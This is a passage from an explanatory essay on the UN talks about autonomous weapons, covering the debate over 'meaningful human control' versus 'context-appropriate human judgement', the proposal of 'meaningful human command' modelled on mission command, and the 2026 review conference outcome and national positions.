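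The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Their group of governmental experts stopped using "meaningful human control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states thought the phrase had become too political. The group's draft as of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2026), used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

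The change of wording did not resolve the main disagreement. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether people could sometimes exercise this control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, which again raises the question of delegation. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation gave an argument related to tracing: human control should stay in the text because, without it, courts could not establish who was legally responsible if an autonomous weapon led to a war crime.

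The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgement to ensure that people use these weapons lawfully.

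The report also describes which weapons it covers. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had urged states not to weaken this description. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' closing stage, the chair understood it to cover weapons based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. On this reading, an officer who picks out a particular enemy formation has determined the targets. If the officer specifies only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, the description covers the weapon. It would therefore cover Wood's anti-tank weapon.

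States agreed on the report but interpreted its central requirement very differently. Russia's delegate said human control was important for obeying the laws of war, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria's delegate said humans must always remain in control. She welcomed the agreement but regretted that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

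These statements support the complaint that the phrase has too many meanings. Russia and Austria can both endorse human control because neither has to accept the other's interpretation of it. Green's worry also applies, since a government that chooses its own form of control can justify approving a weapon by citing a procedure that nobody else has tested.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose to replace the word "control" because they think it implies machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. They argue that as robots become more capable, the people in charge of them will act more like commanders.

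Australian military doctrine distinguishes command from control. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, makes decisions, and leads. Control is narrower. It is authority over part of what subordinates do to carry out orders. Many Western armies practise *mission command*, which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept. Her subordinates then decide how to achieve that result, and may depart from the original plan when circumstances change.

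This realistically describes how people stay in charge of others they cannot watch. It resembles a group leader's anticipatory oversight of her Secretary Agent, and it can be used to answer the argument from autonomy, much as Wood does.

However, mission command relies on trust and a shared understanding of the task. An officer who orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge does not need to tell him to let a school bus cross it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A machine also cannot be answerable for its choices as a lieutenant is, so a commander of machines has to answer for more while understanding her subordinates less. Changing the word does not remove this difficulty, and could hide it if people assume that a machine understands a commander's intentions as a trained soldier would.

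Learning makes the comparison even less favourable. A lieutenant who has learned something in the field can explain it to his commander, who may correct him. If a robot has learned from the habits of the soldiers around it, its commander may not discover the change until the robot does something she did not expect.

### Where the weapons talks stand

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by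 the end of 2026.

According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no single state has a veto, had backed a call for negotiations.

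The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the older phrase. During the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council three days after the conference ended. The ICRC (2026) headlined her speech with the statement that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

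The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that China's account of the talks called for keeping AI "always under human control". President Trump said that the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both governments keep to it, involvement is a weak requirement, because someone who simply presses a button whenever a light comes on would meet it.

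None of these governments argued that human control over weapons is impossible. They disagree about whether international law should require more control than they would choose for themselves, and therefore about how burdensome it would be and who should check it.

There is more agreement about weapons that learn. The ICRC wants a binding treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A weapon that changed its own targeting rules in the field would probably count as unpredictable. Wood, who rejects a general requirement for human oversight of each attack, also thinks states should probably not deploy such weapons.
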